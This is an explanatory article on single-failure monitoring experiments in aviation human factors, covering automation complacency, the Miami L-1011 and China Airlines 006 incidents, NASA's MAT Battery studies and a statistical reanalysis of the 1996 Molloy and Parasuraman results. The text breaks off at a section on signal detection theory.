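# Single-Failure Monitoring Experiments and the First-Failure Effect

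## Supervising an automated system: the terms and the simulated flight task

Single-failure monitoring experiments are laboratory studies in which a person supervises an automated system that fails only once during a session. They grew out of aviation, where pilots spend much of a flight watching equipment that does the flying, and they test whether a person supervising a machine that almost never fails will notice when it does. The central experiments come from the Cognitive Science Laboratory of the Catholic University of America in Washington. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and co-workers there began asking volunteers to supervise automation that watched simulated engine gauges. In 1996 the laboratory ran a version with one failure in thirty minutes, and many participants missed it.

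A single-failure deficit is easy to confuse with a first-failure effect, because the only failure in a session is also the first. A single-failure deficit occurs when people detect a lone automation failure less often than they detect the same event when doing the job by hand. A first-failure effect occurs when people handle the first failure they meet worse than the failures that follow it. The 1996 experiment, which predates the term "first-failure effect", could test only for the deficit, because each session had one failure and so no later failure to compare it with.

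### Failure, reliability and vigilance

An automation failure occurs when the automation does not do its job. In the Catholic University experiments, that job was to detect and correct malfunctions in a simulated aircraft engine, so the automation failed when it neither detected nor corrected a malfunction. A malfunction that it detected and corrected does not count as an automation failure.

Automation reliability is the share of malfunctions that the automation handles correctly. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the second of two reports for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) programmed sixteen malfunctions into every ten-minute block. The automation handled either fourteen of them, a reliability of 87.5 percent, or nine, a reliability of 56.25 percent. Reliability was constant for some participants, staying at one of these figures, and variable for others,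 alternating between the two from block to block.

Reliability also changes the supervisor's job. A person who monitors the gauges by hand in this set-up has to deal with sixteen events in ten minutes. Automation that is 87.5 percent reliable leaves two. At higher reliability, the supervisor mostly waits for something that hardly ever happens. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, define the vigilance decrement as the decline in performance over time in tasks of this sort. The cause is disputed. An earlier proposal attributed the decline to observers withdrawing their effort, while Grier and colleagues hold that watching is hard work and that the attention it takes is limited. Under either account, a supervisor might miss a late failure simply because it came late. An experimenter who wants to attribute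 the miss to the automation therefore needs a comparison group that has monitored by hand for just as long.

### Complacency

The term "complacency", for what automation supposedly does to the people supervising it, came from the coding of incident reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of things that went wrong in flight, and its analysts' coding manual described complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman and colleagues trace the wording to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, which covers the spring and early summer of that year. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research from the MITRE Corporation, opens with the same description.

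The definition may be good enough as a label for a filing system, but it is awkward to measure, because whoever applies it has to judge what a pilot felt and whether the pilot's assumption was unjustified, usually knowing that things went badly. In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener gave a seminar paper whose title asked whether the term was useful for air safety, and he called for experiments on it. A decade later the Navy report still described the term as "poorly defined".

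The Catholic University group defined complacency by behavior. In its studies, and in the sections that follow, complacency means detecting malfunctions less well under automation than under manual control. Experimenters can measure this, but the definition leaves out self-satisfaction, so a participant who misses a malfunction because two other tasks are pressing counts as complacent, as does one who has stopped caring. Critics later objected to this and wanted to reserve the word for people who check less often than is optimal.

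### Two accidents

Two airline accidents illustrate the researchers' concern. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 from New York was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The crew worked on the light for about four minutes. The first officer removed the lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back, and the second officer climbed into a bay under the cockpit to look at the wheel.

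The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) reconstructs what the autopilot did. The flight recorder showed a slight jolt 288 seconds before impact, while the captain was speaking to the second officer. Investigators thought the captain might have pushed on the control wheel while turning to talk. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the aircraft's two autopilots was on, would switch off the function that held the altitude but leave the autopilot engaged in a basic mode that steadies the aircraft's attitude and lets it climb or sink. This change triggers no alarm, but a light on the panel goes out and the letters "ALT" disappear from a display.

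One or both pilots then eased the throttles back, probably to correct the airspeed, and the aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet from the selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. The first officer said that something had happened to the altitude seven seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades. Both bulbs in the nose-wheel light had burned out. Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the crash and two died later of their injuries.

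The second accident killed nobody, but two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured. On 19 February 1985 China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was at 41,000 feet off California, nearly ten hours out of Taipei, when its No. 4 engine lost power. Uneven thrust makes an aircraft swing and roll towards the dead engine. Boeing's training manual told pilots to counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. The captain left the autopilot on while the speed fell, then disconnected it to bring the nose down faster. The aircraft rolled to the right and dropped out of control, and he did not regain stable flight until 9,500 feet. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and lists over-reliance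 on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It notes that the crew had been "relegated to the role of monitors" for almost the whole flight, and that both research and accident statistics gave evidence that people monitor poorly.

Neither autopilot broke. The NTSB found nothing wrong with the L-1011 before impact except the two bulbs, and the 747's autopilot did what its design allowed. These were automation failures only in the broad sense that the automation was not doing, or could not keep doing, what the crew relied on it to do. In both cockpits, something more urgent had also taken the crew's attention. The investigators of the Miami crash wrote that as automatic equipment becomes more reliable, crews rely on it more and let other pressing matters displace their own supervision of the instruments.

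That account is plausible, but accidents are poor evidence for it. Investigators study the flights on which nobody noticed the problem in time. They do not know how many crews saw the altitude slipping and corrected it, or whether the same pilots would have done better flying by hand. An experimenter can investigate both questions by choosing when the automation fails and presenting the same event to people who have no automation.

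### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The experiments required a task enough like flying to keep a volunteer busy but simple enough to learn in an afternoon. NASA already had one, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MAT Battery. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, describe it as a set of computer tasks modelled on what crew members do in flight, which non-pilots can perform on a desktop computer. The tasks appear in separate windows on one screen and all run at once.

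In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the first of the two Navy reports, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) rewrote the software so that an experimenter could automate the gauge task and script when the automation would fail. When realism and experimental control conflicted, they chose control, at least for the early studies. The battery also has a radio task, in which the participant listens through headphones for a call sign and changes frequencies, but the experiment on automation failure in the second Navy report used only the other three tasks.

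In the tracking task, a green circle representing the aircraft's deviation from its course moves around a window under a disturbance that the software builds from several sine waves. The participant uses a joystick to keep the circle inside a small dashed rectangle at the centre. The joystick sets the circle's speed, so if the participant lets go, the circle drifts towards the edge instead of returning to the centre. The software samples the circle's position ten times a second and computes the average error as the root mean square distance from the centre.

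The second is fuel management. The window shows six tanks connected by eight pumps. The participant has to keep two main tanks at 2,500 gallons each while each drains at 800 gallons a minute. With no fuel pumped in, a main tank would empty in a little over three minutes. The participant turns pumps on and off with the number keys, and each pump moves fuel in one direction only, at 400 to 800 gallons a minute. Occasionally a pump fails and its indicator turns red, and the participant has to route fuel another way until the pump recovers.

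Tracking needs the hand and eye almost continuously, and fuel management needs planning. Both compete for participants' attention, as the nose-wheel light and the dead engine did for the crews' attention in the two cockpits. In the multiple-task condition, participants do both tasks by hand while automation manages the engine. In the single-task condition, they only watch the automation.

### The automated gauges

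The engine window has four vertical gauges, which show the temperature and pressure of each of two engines. Each pointer jitters within one mark of the middle of its scale. Above the gauges are a green light that reads "OK" and a red warning light.

A malfunction begins when one pointer shifts and starts to jitter around a point above or below the middle. Under manual control, the participant has to notice this and press the key for that gauge. Under automation, if the system works, the red light comes on, the response keys stop working, and the pointer returns to the middle after 4 seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues included the delay so that the participant could tell that the automation had found and fixed the fault.

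If the automation fails, the pointer shifts in the same way, but the red light stays dark and the green one stays lit. The participant has 10 seconds from the start of the shift to press the correct key. A correct press immediately returns the pointer to the middle, where it holds still for 1.5 seconds as confirmation. If the participant doesn't press a key, the software resets the pointer after 10 seconds and the session continues. The software logs each detection and its time to a tenth of a second, along with any key presses made when nothing was wrong.

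The lights therefore do not help participants find a failure. The red light comes on during events that need no action, while the green "OK" stays on during events that do. A participant who waits for an alarm will miss every failure, much as the Eastern crew could have learned of the lost altitude hold only by noticing that a light had gone out. The pointers, however, are always on the screen and move the same way whether or not the automation is working, so anyone who looks at the right gauge during those 10 seconds can see what the automation has missed. The task tests supervision because it takes no knowledge of engines, and the correct response is a single key press that participants have already practised by hand.

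The misses in the multiple-task condition are hard to attribute to unreadable gauges. Both groups in the second Navy report had high detection rates under manual control, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that detection was also very efficient when monitoring the automation was a participant's only task.

The instructions are a weaker point. The experimenters in the second Navy report told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching what it missed. But they also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, since the gauges were now automated. Someone who followed that instruction would look at the gauges less often and so miss some failures, without being complacent in the ordinary sense.

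At its most reliable, in the 1992 experiment, the automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, a failure rate no airline would accept from an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could do harm even when automation is between 99 and 100 percent reliable, but participants who see a failure every few minutes are repeatedly reminded to check it.

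## 1970 to 1993: Experiments before the single-failure study

Experiments with a single event per session came before research on automation. In 1970 the psychologists Loeb and Binford asked listeners to monitor a series of noise pulses for an hour at a time and report the one pulse in each session that was slightly louder than the rest. Listeners missed it more often when it came late in the hour than when it came early.

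Loeb and Binford used no automation, so overreliance on a machine cannot explain their listeners' late misses. These misses are a vigilance decrement in a task with only one signal.

In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the dispute over the decrement's cause from Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, which found a robust decline in performance after the first half hour. Observers might become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or miss signals because they spend part of the watch looking elsewhere or daydreaming. The last explanation is closest to what people in aviation meant by complacency. A session with one signal can't distinguish between the three because each observer contributes only one hit or miss.

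The rarity of a target itself affects how often people detect it. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the late 1960s in which a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and observers looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. The experimenters varied the share of such rows from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were more common, observers caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that people who seldom see a target become less ready to report one. A supervisor whose automation corrects most malfunctions might therefore miss more of the rest, even if the supervisor's attitude toward the machine has not changed.

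Wickens and Kessel also reported some evidence in 1981 that people monitor a system better when they operate it themselves than when they only watch it. This was relevant to air traffic controllers, who were about to do much more watching.

### A radar task with two missed conflicts

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was partway through a twenty-year plan to modernize air traffic control. As part of the plan, computers would detect potential conflicts between aircraft and alert the controller. The planners expected the computers to miss some conflicts and wanted controllers to stay alert for those. Nobody knew whether people in such a passive role could do that, particularly if the misses were few and hard to see.

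Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested forty paid university students with no air traffic control training at the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City. Each student spent two hours at a console built to look like a radar unit, with recorded control-room noise in the background. The screen showed two diagonal flight paths that did not cross, with eight aircraft on each. Text beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed.

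The students looked for two kinds of event, each of which stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. In the easy kind, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude to show that its altitude transmitter had broken. In the hard kind, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. Neither aircraft looked wrong on its own, so a student could find the pair only by comparing altitudes across the screen. The student then had to judge whether the two were closing on each other and, if they were, assign one of them a new altitude. Nine events occurred every half hour, and six of them were same-altitude pairs.

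Half the students worked unaided. The other half had a computer aid that put a message in the corner of the display whenever it detected a same-altitude pair. The aid detected 22 of the 24 such pairs that appeared over the two hours, a reliability of about 92 percent. The two it missed were both real conflicts, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. To reduce the chance that one peculiar event would decide the result, Thackray and Touchstone had the aid miss the sixth and thirty-third events for half the aided students and the seventh and thirty-fourth for the rest. They told all the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching them was an important part of the job.

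Both groups watched the same traffic for the same length of time, so the unaided students' results are a baseline for how well people detect these conflicts by hand at each point in the session. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that the aided students would rely on the aid more and more, and would therefore detect conflicts more slowly and miss more of them than the unaided students, with the greatest difference at the end.

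| | First failure of the aid | Last failure of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection time, aided students | 28.2 s | 26.0 s |
| Mean detection time, unaided students | 14.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Detected, aided students | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Detected, unaided students | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Over both events, the aided students detected 35 of 40 conflicts (87.5 percent) and the unaided students 36 of 40 (90 percent). Thackray and Touchstone report that all the misses came in the last half hour, so all 40 students detected the first conflict and nine missed the second.

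The aid slowed students down early in the session, whereas the experimenters had expected it to do so late. Aided students took twice as long as unaided students to find the first conflict that the aid missed, a statistically significant difference of 14.1 seconds. By the last missed conflict, the difference had shrunk to 2.1 seconds and was no longer significant.

The gap closed by 12 seconds, mostly because the unaided students slowed by 9.8 seconds. The aided students sped up by only 2.2 seconds, so the change should not be attributed to their learning to watch properly. After fifteen minutes they were already at least as slow as the unaided students were after nearly two hours, and they stayed near that level while fatigue slowed the unaided students to match. Consistent with fatigue, the unaided students' average time to find a same-altitude pair rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour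 to 30.4 in the second.

The average times for the last conflict probably make both groups look better than they were. Students who missed it let the full 90 seconds pass. The published times vary too little to include waits that long, so the averages almost certainly cover only the students who noticed the conflict.

The aided students' times for the first conflict also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds against just under 7 for the unaided students. The aided times had a long tail of slow responses. Perhaps some students kept comparing altitudes despite the aid while others waited for its messages. The average of 28.2 seconds would not show such a difference, and twenty people are too few to estimate how many did each.

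### Why Thackray and Touchstone found no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the aid had not made the students less alert or less efficient at detection, mainly because the two groups' detection rates were almost identical. They also noted that no student in either group missed an X, and that students found the Xs about as quickly at the end of the session as at the start, which suggested that everybody was still scanning the screen. The students' self-ratings also supported the conclusion. Average boredom rose from about 3 to about 6 on a nine-point scale over the two hours, and attentiveness fell, but the two groups did not differ on these measures or on the effort they said the task took.

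As an explanation, they suggested that the aided students saw themselves as the computer's backup and took the role seriously. In their experience, college students tended to treat the simulated traffic as real. That may be right, although Mackworth had found that urging observers to be especially attentive did nothing to prevent the vigilance decrement. Giving people a specific job may work better than urging them to try hard.

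Another possible explanation is that searching for Xs kept students looking at the information they needed to detect conflicts. The Xs replaced altitude figures, so students had to keep checking the altitude of every aircraft on the screen. The aid relieved them of comparing the altitudes but not of looking at them, whereas much cockpit automation relieves pilots of both.

The detection rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. For the last conflict, the comparison is between 15 of 20 people and 16 of 20. Even if only 10 aided students had caught it, the difference would not have reached the usual five percent threshold on a two-sided exact test, so an experiment this size could have missed a considerable deficit. Experiments with rare failures generally have this problem. When the automation fails only once or twice, each participant supplies only one or two yes-or-no results, so measuring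 a rate takes many participants.

Because the aid failed twice, the experiment also allows a comparison of first and later failures. There was no first-failure effect in detection, since all the aided students caught the aid's first miss and a quarter of them overlooked the second. Their detection times for the two were nearly equal. But the students were fresh at the first failure and tired at the second, and the aided students were about 14 seconds slower than the unaided students on the first and 2 seconds slower on the second. Those differences could be a starting point for arguing for a first-failure effect in response time, but Thackray and Touchstone did not make that argument. They compared the groups separately for each failure and were studying complacency, which they expected to grow.

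They wrote that complacency might not be much of a problem over relatively short periods of monitoring, and that their experiment could not settle the question for future systems, whose failure rates would probably be extremely low. They thought a definitive answer might require long field studies with infrequent failures, under real or highly realistic conditions.

### Adding the other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), of Catholic University, objected instead in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that the students at the radar console had only one task. People may watch the automation simply because they have nothing else to do. Pilots have other tasks, as the crews in the Miami and China Airlines accidents did.

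In two experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 40 people on the engine gauges of the MAT Battery, each for four 30-minute sessions. In the first, 24 people supervised the automated gauges while doing the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand. In the second, the other 16 had only the gauges to supervise. The 1992 Navy report gives an earlier account of the first experiment and includes much of the detail.

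Participants trained for ten minutes on all three tasks by hand, with instructions to give each equal attention. The experimenters then automated the gauges. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and variable for others, at the two levels given in the Navy report.

A 2010 review gives the lower level as 52 percent instead of 56.25 percent. That can't be right, because no whole number of malfunctions out of sixteen equals 52 percent.

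Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it in a particular setting, and that the attitude hardens each time they encounter it again in the same way. Langer called this premature cognitive commitment, and listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that produce it. If complacency developed this way, people should become complacent about automation that always behaves the same, even when it is not very good, and less so about automation whose quality keeps changing. Users of the two kinds should start out alike and diverge over time.

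The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the other eleven. Overall, the constant-reliability group detected 33 percent of the automation failures and the variable-reliability group detected 82 percent. The variable-reliability group climbed above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed low.

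When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected nearly all of the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. This result reconciles the experiment with the radar study, because monitoring automation for two hours did not by itself produce poor detection in either laboratory. Detection was poor when people monitored automation of constant reliability while also doing other tasks. The reconciliation is imperfect because the two laboratories used different displays, and the 16 students watching four gauges had an easier task than the 20 students comparing sixteen altitudes.

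Parasuraman and colleagues could also rule out several simpler explanations for the variable group's better monitoring. The two groups in the multiple-task experiment had been about equally good at the gauges during manual practice. They responded equally quickly to the failures they detected, so the variable group had not gained accuracy by taking longer. It had not neglected the flying either, since the two groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management. The variable group monitored better with no measurable loss on the other tasks, which suggests that the constant group had spare attention it was not using on the gauges.

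The number of failures does not explain the difference either. People with constant low reliability had seven failures to catch in every block, more than the variable group got on average, yet they did no better than people with constant high reliability, who had two. From the vigilance literature, one would expect the low-reliability group to do better, since its failures were more than three times as common. But with 24 people split among four conditions, each condition had only about six, so this was a weak test of whether the level of reliability matters. The null result deserves less weight than the difference between constant and variable reliability.

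The evidence for Langer's theory is weaker than the evidence for the finding it predicted. The detection scores show that people monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but any theory in which steady conditions lead people to check less would predict the same result. Someone whose habit was to check rarely would produce the same scores as someone who formed a premature belief about the automation in the first ten minutes.

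### Missing the same kind of failure again and again

The failures in the 1993 experiment should not have been surprising for long, unlike a single failure, which might be easy to miss because it is unexpected. Before the last two blocks, each participant in the constant high-reliability condition met twenty failures, two in every ten minutes, while each participant in the low-reliability condition met seventy. At a detection rate of one in three, a participant in the high-reliability condition would have caught about seven and missed thirteen. People went on missing these regular failures for well over an hour, although their instructions had warned them to expect some.

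The design of the gauge task partly explains how this could go on. After a miss, the pointer resets itself and the participant gets no sign that a failure occurred, so only the failures participants detect can remind them that the automation fails. Someone who rarely checks the gauges will see few failures and may reasonably conclude that few occur. Mackworth had found that feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the vigilance decrement, but participants in the gauge task got feedback only on their successes.

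In the last twenty minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. All sixteen malfunctions in each block now needed a key press, as they had in practice. Participants whose automation had been set at a constant reliability improved, but still did worse than the variable group. Some of them evidently took a while to realize that the automation was no longer correcting malfunctions, or never did, even though one occurred about every 40 seconds.

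The experiment shows a deficit in the constant group that lasted across many failures. It is not evidence of a first-failure effect, because it does not isolate the response to the first failure. The groups were closest in the first block, when participants met their first failures, and the constant group's deficit became clear only after about 20 minutes under automation.

The comparison with manual control is less reliable than the comparison between the groups. Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn later summarized the study in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a collection of papers from a symposium on aviation psychology. They reported an average detection rate of about 32 percent under automation, against more than 75 percent by hand. The manual figure came from practice at the start, when participants were fresh, and nobody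 in the experiment did all three tasks by hand for two hours. The radar study had a group that worked by hand throughout, and its members got steadily slower.

A follow-up in the same collection partly fills this gap. Eighteen non-pilots did the three tasks for nine ten-minute blocks. A control group had automated gauges throughout. A second group took over the gauges by hand for the fifth block, then returned them to automation. A third group did the same, except that participants whose failure detection rate had met a 57 percent threshold kept the automation.

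For the first forty minutes, all three groups detected about 35 percent of the failures. During the manual block, the two groups that switched detected failures much better than they had under automation. Tiredness can't explain the earlier poor detection if the same people did better when they were more tired. In the sixth block, with the automation back on, the groups that had switched still detected about 60 percent of failures, compared with about 30 percent for the control group. The difference shrank over the following blocks. In a further study, people who did the gauge task manually twice, in the fifth and eighth blocks, kept more of the benefit.

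How long the automation stays on seems to matter too. In the other experiment of the 1992 Navy report, participants alternated between ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes with every task under manual control. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss in performance when participants resumed manual control of the automated task. But participants still monitored the automation inconsistently. The experimenters had put small deviations into it, such as a slow drift in the tracking or a late response on the gauges, and asked participants to report them afterwards. Participants reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40 percent in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management. Some may have noticed a deviation and forgotten it, so these figures are at best a rough measure of how well they monitored.

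Most participants in these experiments had never flown an aircraft. The group did test eight experienced pilots, who detected about 70 percent of malfunctions by hand and about 55 percent of failures under automation. In Morrison's collection, Parasuraman and co-authors stress that pilots and non-pilots showed the same pattern. Detection fell in both groups, but the pilots lost about 15 percentage points, while the non-pilots in the main study lost more than 40. Eight pilots are too few to establish how much protection experience gives, though the figures are compatible with its giving a lot.

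### The objection that automation does not fail this often

The level of reliability had made no difference between 56 and 88 percent. In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a wider range of reliabilities with the same kind of task and found that the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures people detected. The earlier null result probably came from having too few people at each level, or from comparing levels too close together.

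This finding is worrying because it suggests that better automation comes with worse supervision, but the person and the machine together may still do better. Suppose that automation corrects 60 of every 100 malfunctions and the supervisor detects and corrects half of the rest, so that 20 get through. If the automation instead corrects 95 and the supervisor catches only one of the remaining five, four get through. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system can become safer while the supervisor's detection rate falls. But a falling rate does mean that the supervisor contributes less as a backup, so designers should not count on the supervisor to catch most of what the automation misses.

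Even the high-reliability condition was far less reliable than the automation in an airliner. Automation that is 87.5 percent reliable misses one malfunction in eight, which in these sessions meant twelve failures an hour. The radar aid was more realistic, with one failure an hour, but it still missed about 8 percent of the same-altitude pairs.

Critics could object that the experiments were therefore weak evidence about pilots. Participants who meet a dozen failures an hour can learn how often the automation fails and decide how much to check it. Pilots whose autopilot has worked on every flight for years cannot learn this from experience. They may also have much better reason to trust the automation than a student who has been told it will fail, so pilots and students might miss failures for different reasons.

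The unrealistic failure rate could have biased the results in either direction. Frequent failures might have kept participants more alert than a pilot would be, in which case the laboratory had understated the problem. The findings on rare signals and the results of May and colleagues both lean that way. But a rare failure might stand out more from the rest of the session, and people who had hardly ever had to intervene might have more attention free to notice it. Experiments with a failure every five minutes could not show which effect would be stronger when failures were years apart. In 1996, the laboratory ran an experiment in which the automation failed once in half an hour.

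## 1996: One automation failure in thirty minutes

Robert Molloy, who had worked on the 1993 experiments, ran the new study with Parasuraman. They published it in the journal *Human Factors* as *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996). Thirty-six students each worked through two half-hour sessions, and the automation failed once per session. Participants in the most reliable condition of the 1993 experiments had met six failures in the same amount of time.

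The aid in the FAA's radar experiment had failed even more rarely, but its users had only one task. Molloy and Parasuraman combined a rare failure with the competing tasks that had been associated with poor monitoring in 1993. They also varied when the failure occurred, because Loeb and Binford's listeners had missed a lone signal more often late in a watch than early.

### Three groups and one event per session

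Molloy and Parasuraman put twelve students in each of three groups. The multiple-task group did the full flight simulation, much as participants had in 1993, and the single-task group only watched the gauges. The third group did a plain visual task, unrelated to aircraft, that depended on judging the size of squares. The abstract describes this as a simple vigilance task, though it also uses "automation failure" for the event this group had to detect.

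Every student began with two practice blocks. One lasted five minutes and contained a single signal, which the student had to detect without automation. The detection rate in this block is the manual baseline. The two 30-minute sessions followed.

In each session the failure came in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. Every student had one session of each kind, and the experimenters counterbalanced the order, so some students had the early failure in their first session and others in their second. Otherwise, tiredness or practice from the first session could have been mistaken for an effect of the failure's timing.

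The failure came either early, followed by at least twenty minutes without another, or late, after at least twenty minutes without any. Students had no way of knowing which kind of session they were in.

Each student contributed one yes-or-no result from the practice block and two from the sessions, so each group of twelve supplied 12 practice results and 24 session results.

### The size of the deficit

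The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Group | Manual practice, one signal in 5 minutes | Sessions, one failure in 30 minutes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flight tasks | 10 of 12 (83%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 25 points |
| Gauge monitoring alone | 12 of 12 (100%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 12.5 points |
| Square-size task | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 42 points |

In the multiple-task group, students missed one in six signals during practice and five in twelve failures during the sessions, a miss rate two and a half times as high. People cite the study for this single-failure deficit. Detection fell half as much in the single-task group, and that drop was not statistically significant. The largest drop was in the group with the squares, which had no engine to look after and no other task.

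According to the paper's text, two of 24 participants missed the practice signal, but the table lists two groups of twelve at 83 percent, which makes four misses. The text may refer only to the two groups that watched engine gauges, which had two misses between them. If instead only two people missed across the two groups listed at 83 percent, their practice rate was 92 percent and both drops in detection were about eight points larger than the table shows. Detection fell under either reading, but the exact baseline is uncertain.

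The small sample sizes matter more. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying detection rates that are plausible given a result. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of about 39 to 76 percent for 14 detections out of 24, and about 55 to 95 percent for 10 out of 12. Both results are compatible with any rate between 55 and 76 percent.

Even the range for the sessions is too narrow, because the 24 results came from twelve people, two from each. Someone who checks the gauges often will probably catch both failures, and someone who rarely checks will probably miss both. If each person's two results always agreed, the experiment would have only twelve independent observations, and the range would widen to about 32 to 81 percent. The correct range is somewhere between that and the range for the sessions.

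Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split a given number of detections at least this unevenly, leads to the same conclusion. If every result is treated as coming from a different person, the drop has a two-sided probability of about 0.26 in the multiple-task group, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 0.03 in the squares group. The test is crude, and one that compares each person's results in practice and in the sessions could be more sensitive. Still, the raw counts for the multiple-task group, which resembles a cockpit crew, are weak evidence on their own. The 1993 experiments, in which a similar group did much worse under automation than by hand across many failures, strengthen that evidence.

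The two gauge groups can also be compared directly, without the practice block. Both watched automated gauges for the same length of time and differed only in whether they had other work. The single-task group caught 21 failures and the multiple-task group caught 14. The same crude test gives a probability just under 0.05, although it again treats two results from one person as independent. This comparison supports the claim that other tasks make a lone failure easier to miss, but it cannot show what automation adds, because both groups had it.

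The 1996 students detected 58 percent of the single failures. In the same laboratory's 1993 experiment, participants with constant-reliability automation detected 33 percent, although they met two failures or more every ten minutes. If rarity alone made a failure harder to notice, the 1996 students should have done worse. Other differences between the experiments could easily explain the gap. The 1993 participants supervised the automation for two hours in all, and half of the 1996 failures came in the first ten minutes of a session, when people had usually not yet settled into a habit. Still, the comparison is a reason not to read the 1996 result as proof that failures become steadily harder to detect as they become rarer. The experiment by May, Molloy and Parasuraman is better evidence for that, because it varied reliability directly.

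### Early and late failures

In the multiple-task group and the squares group, more students detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. In the single-task group, students detected it equally well in both periods.

The totals limit how well each group can have done late in the session. The multiple-task group faced twelve early failures and twelve late ones and caught 14. Since it caught more of the early ones, it caught at most six of the late ones, so at least half the students missed a failure that came after twenty minutes. By the same reasoning, the squares group caught at most four of its twelve late events. The single-task group's 21 detections cannot be divided evenly, so "equally well" must mean something like eleven in one period and ten in the other.

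The 25-point deficit therefore came mostly, and perhaps entirely, from the last ten minutes. The multiple-task group must have caught at least eight of its twelve early failures, or 67 percent. If it caught ten, it matched its rate in practice and had no early deficit. If it caught eight early and six late, the most even split the totals allow, students were 17 points worse than in practice at the early failures and 33 points worse at the late ones. The average of 58 percent describes neither the early nor the late failures well. A designer who wants to know how a supervisor will respond to a lone failure would need the figure for the time when it is likely to happen, which for a reliable system is usually late.

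The early-late comparison is the best-controlled part of the experiment. The same people did the same tasks under the same automation in both conditions, and counterbalancing spread any effect of session order over both. But the sample is small. With twelve people, an exact test on paired results can reach the five percent threshold only if at least six more people catch the early failure than the late one. In the multiple-task group, that would require ten early detections and four late, or a wider split. The pattern is more credible because it appeared in two groups and agrees with the 1970 result for a lone sound.

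Response times add little here because they exist only for failures that someone noticed, as with the last conflict in the radar study. In the multiple-task group, the average for late failures can include at most six people, the ones who were watching most attentively. Such an average can hold steady, or even improve, while the group as a whole gets worse. A fair measure of delay would have to include the people who never responded, for instance by counting them as having taken the full time available.

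The watches were also short, lasting at most thirty minutes, whereas a pilot on an ocean crossing may monitor for many hours. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of Mackworth's observers dropped steeply in the first thirty minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. If monitoring automated gauges follows the same pattern, a failure between the twentieth and thirtieth minute falls near the end of the steep part, and a later one might not be much harder to catch. A half-hour session can't show whether it does. Hemmerich and colleagues also note that the smooth curve describes groups and that individuals seldom follow it. Two results per person can't show how any one student's attention changed during the session.

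### Did students see the failure and say nothing?

Psychologists often use signal detection theory to separate two of the reasons for missing a signal. The observer may have become worse at telling the signal from its background, which is a loss of sensitivity, or more reluctant to report it, which is a stricter criterion. Distinguishing the two requires data on false alarms, which are responses made when nothing happened. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize much of the vigilance literature because both causes lower the detection rate and common tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate sensitivity or the criterion reliably.

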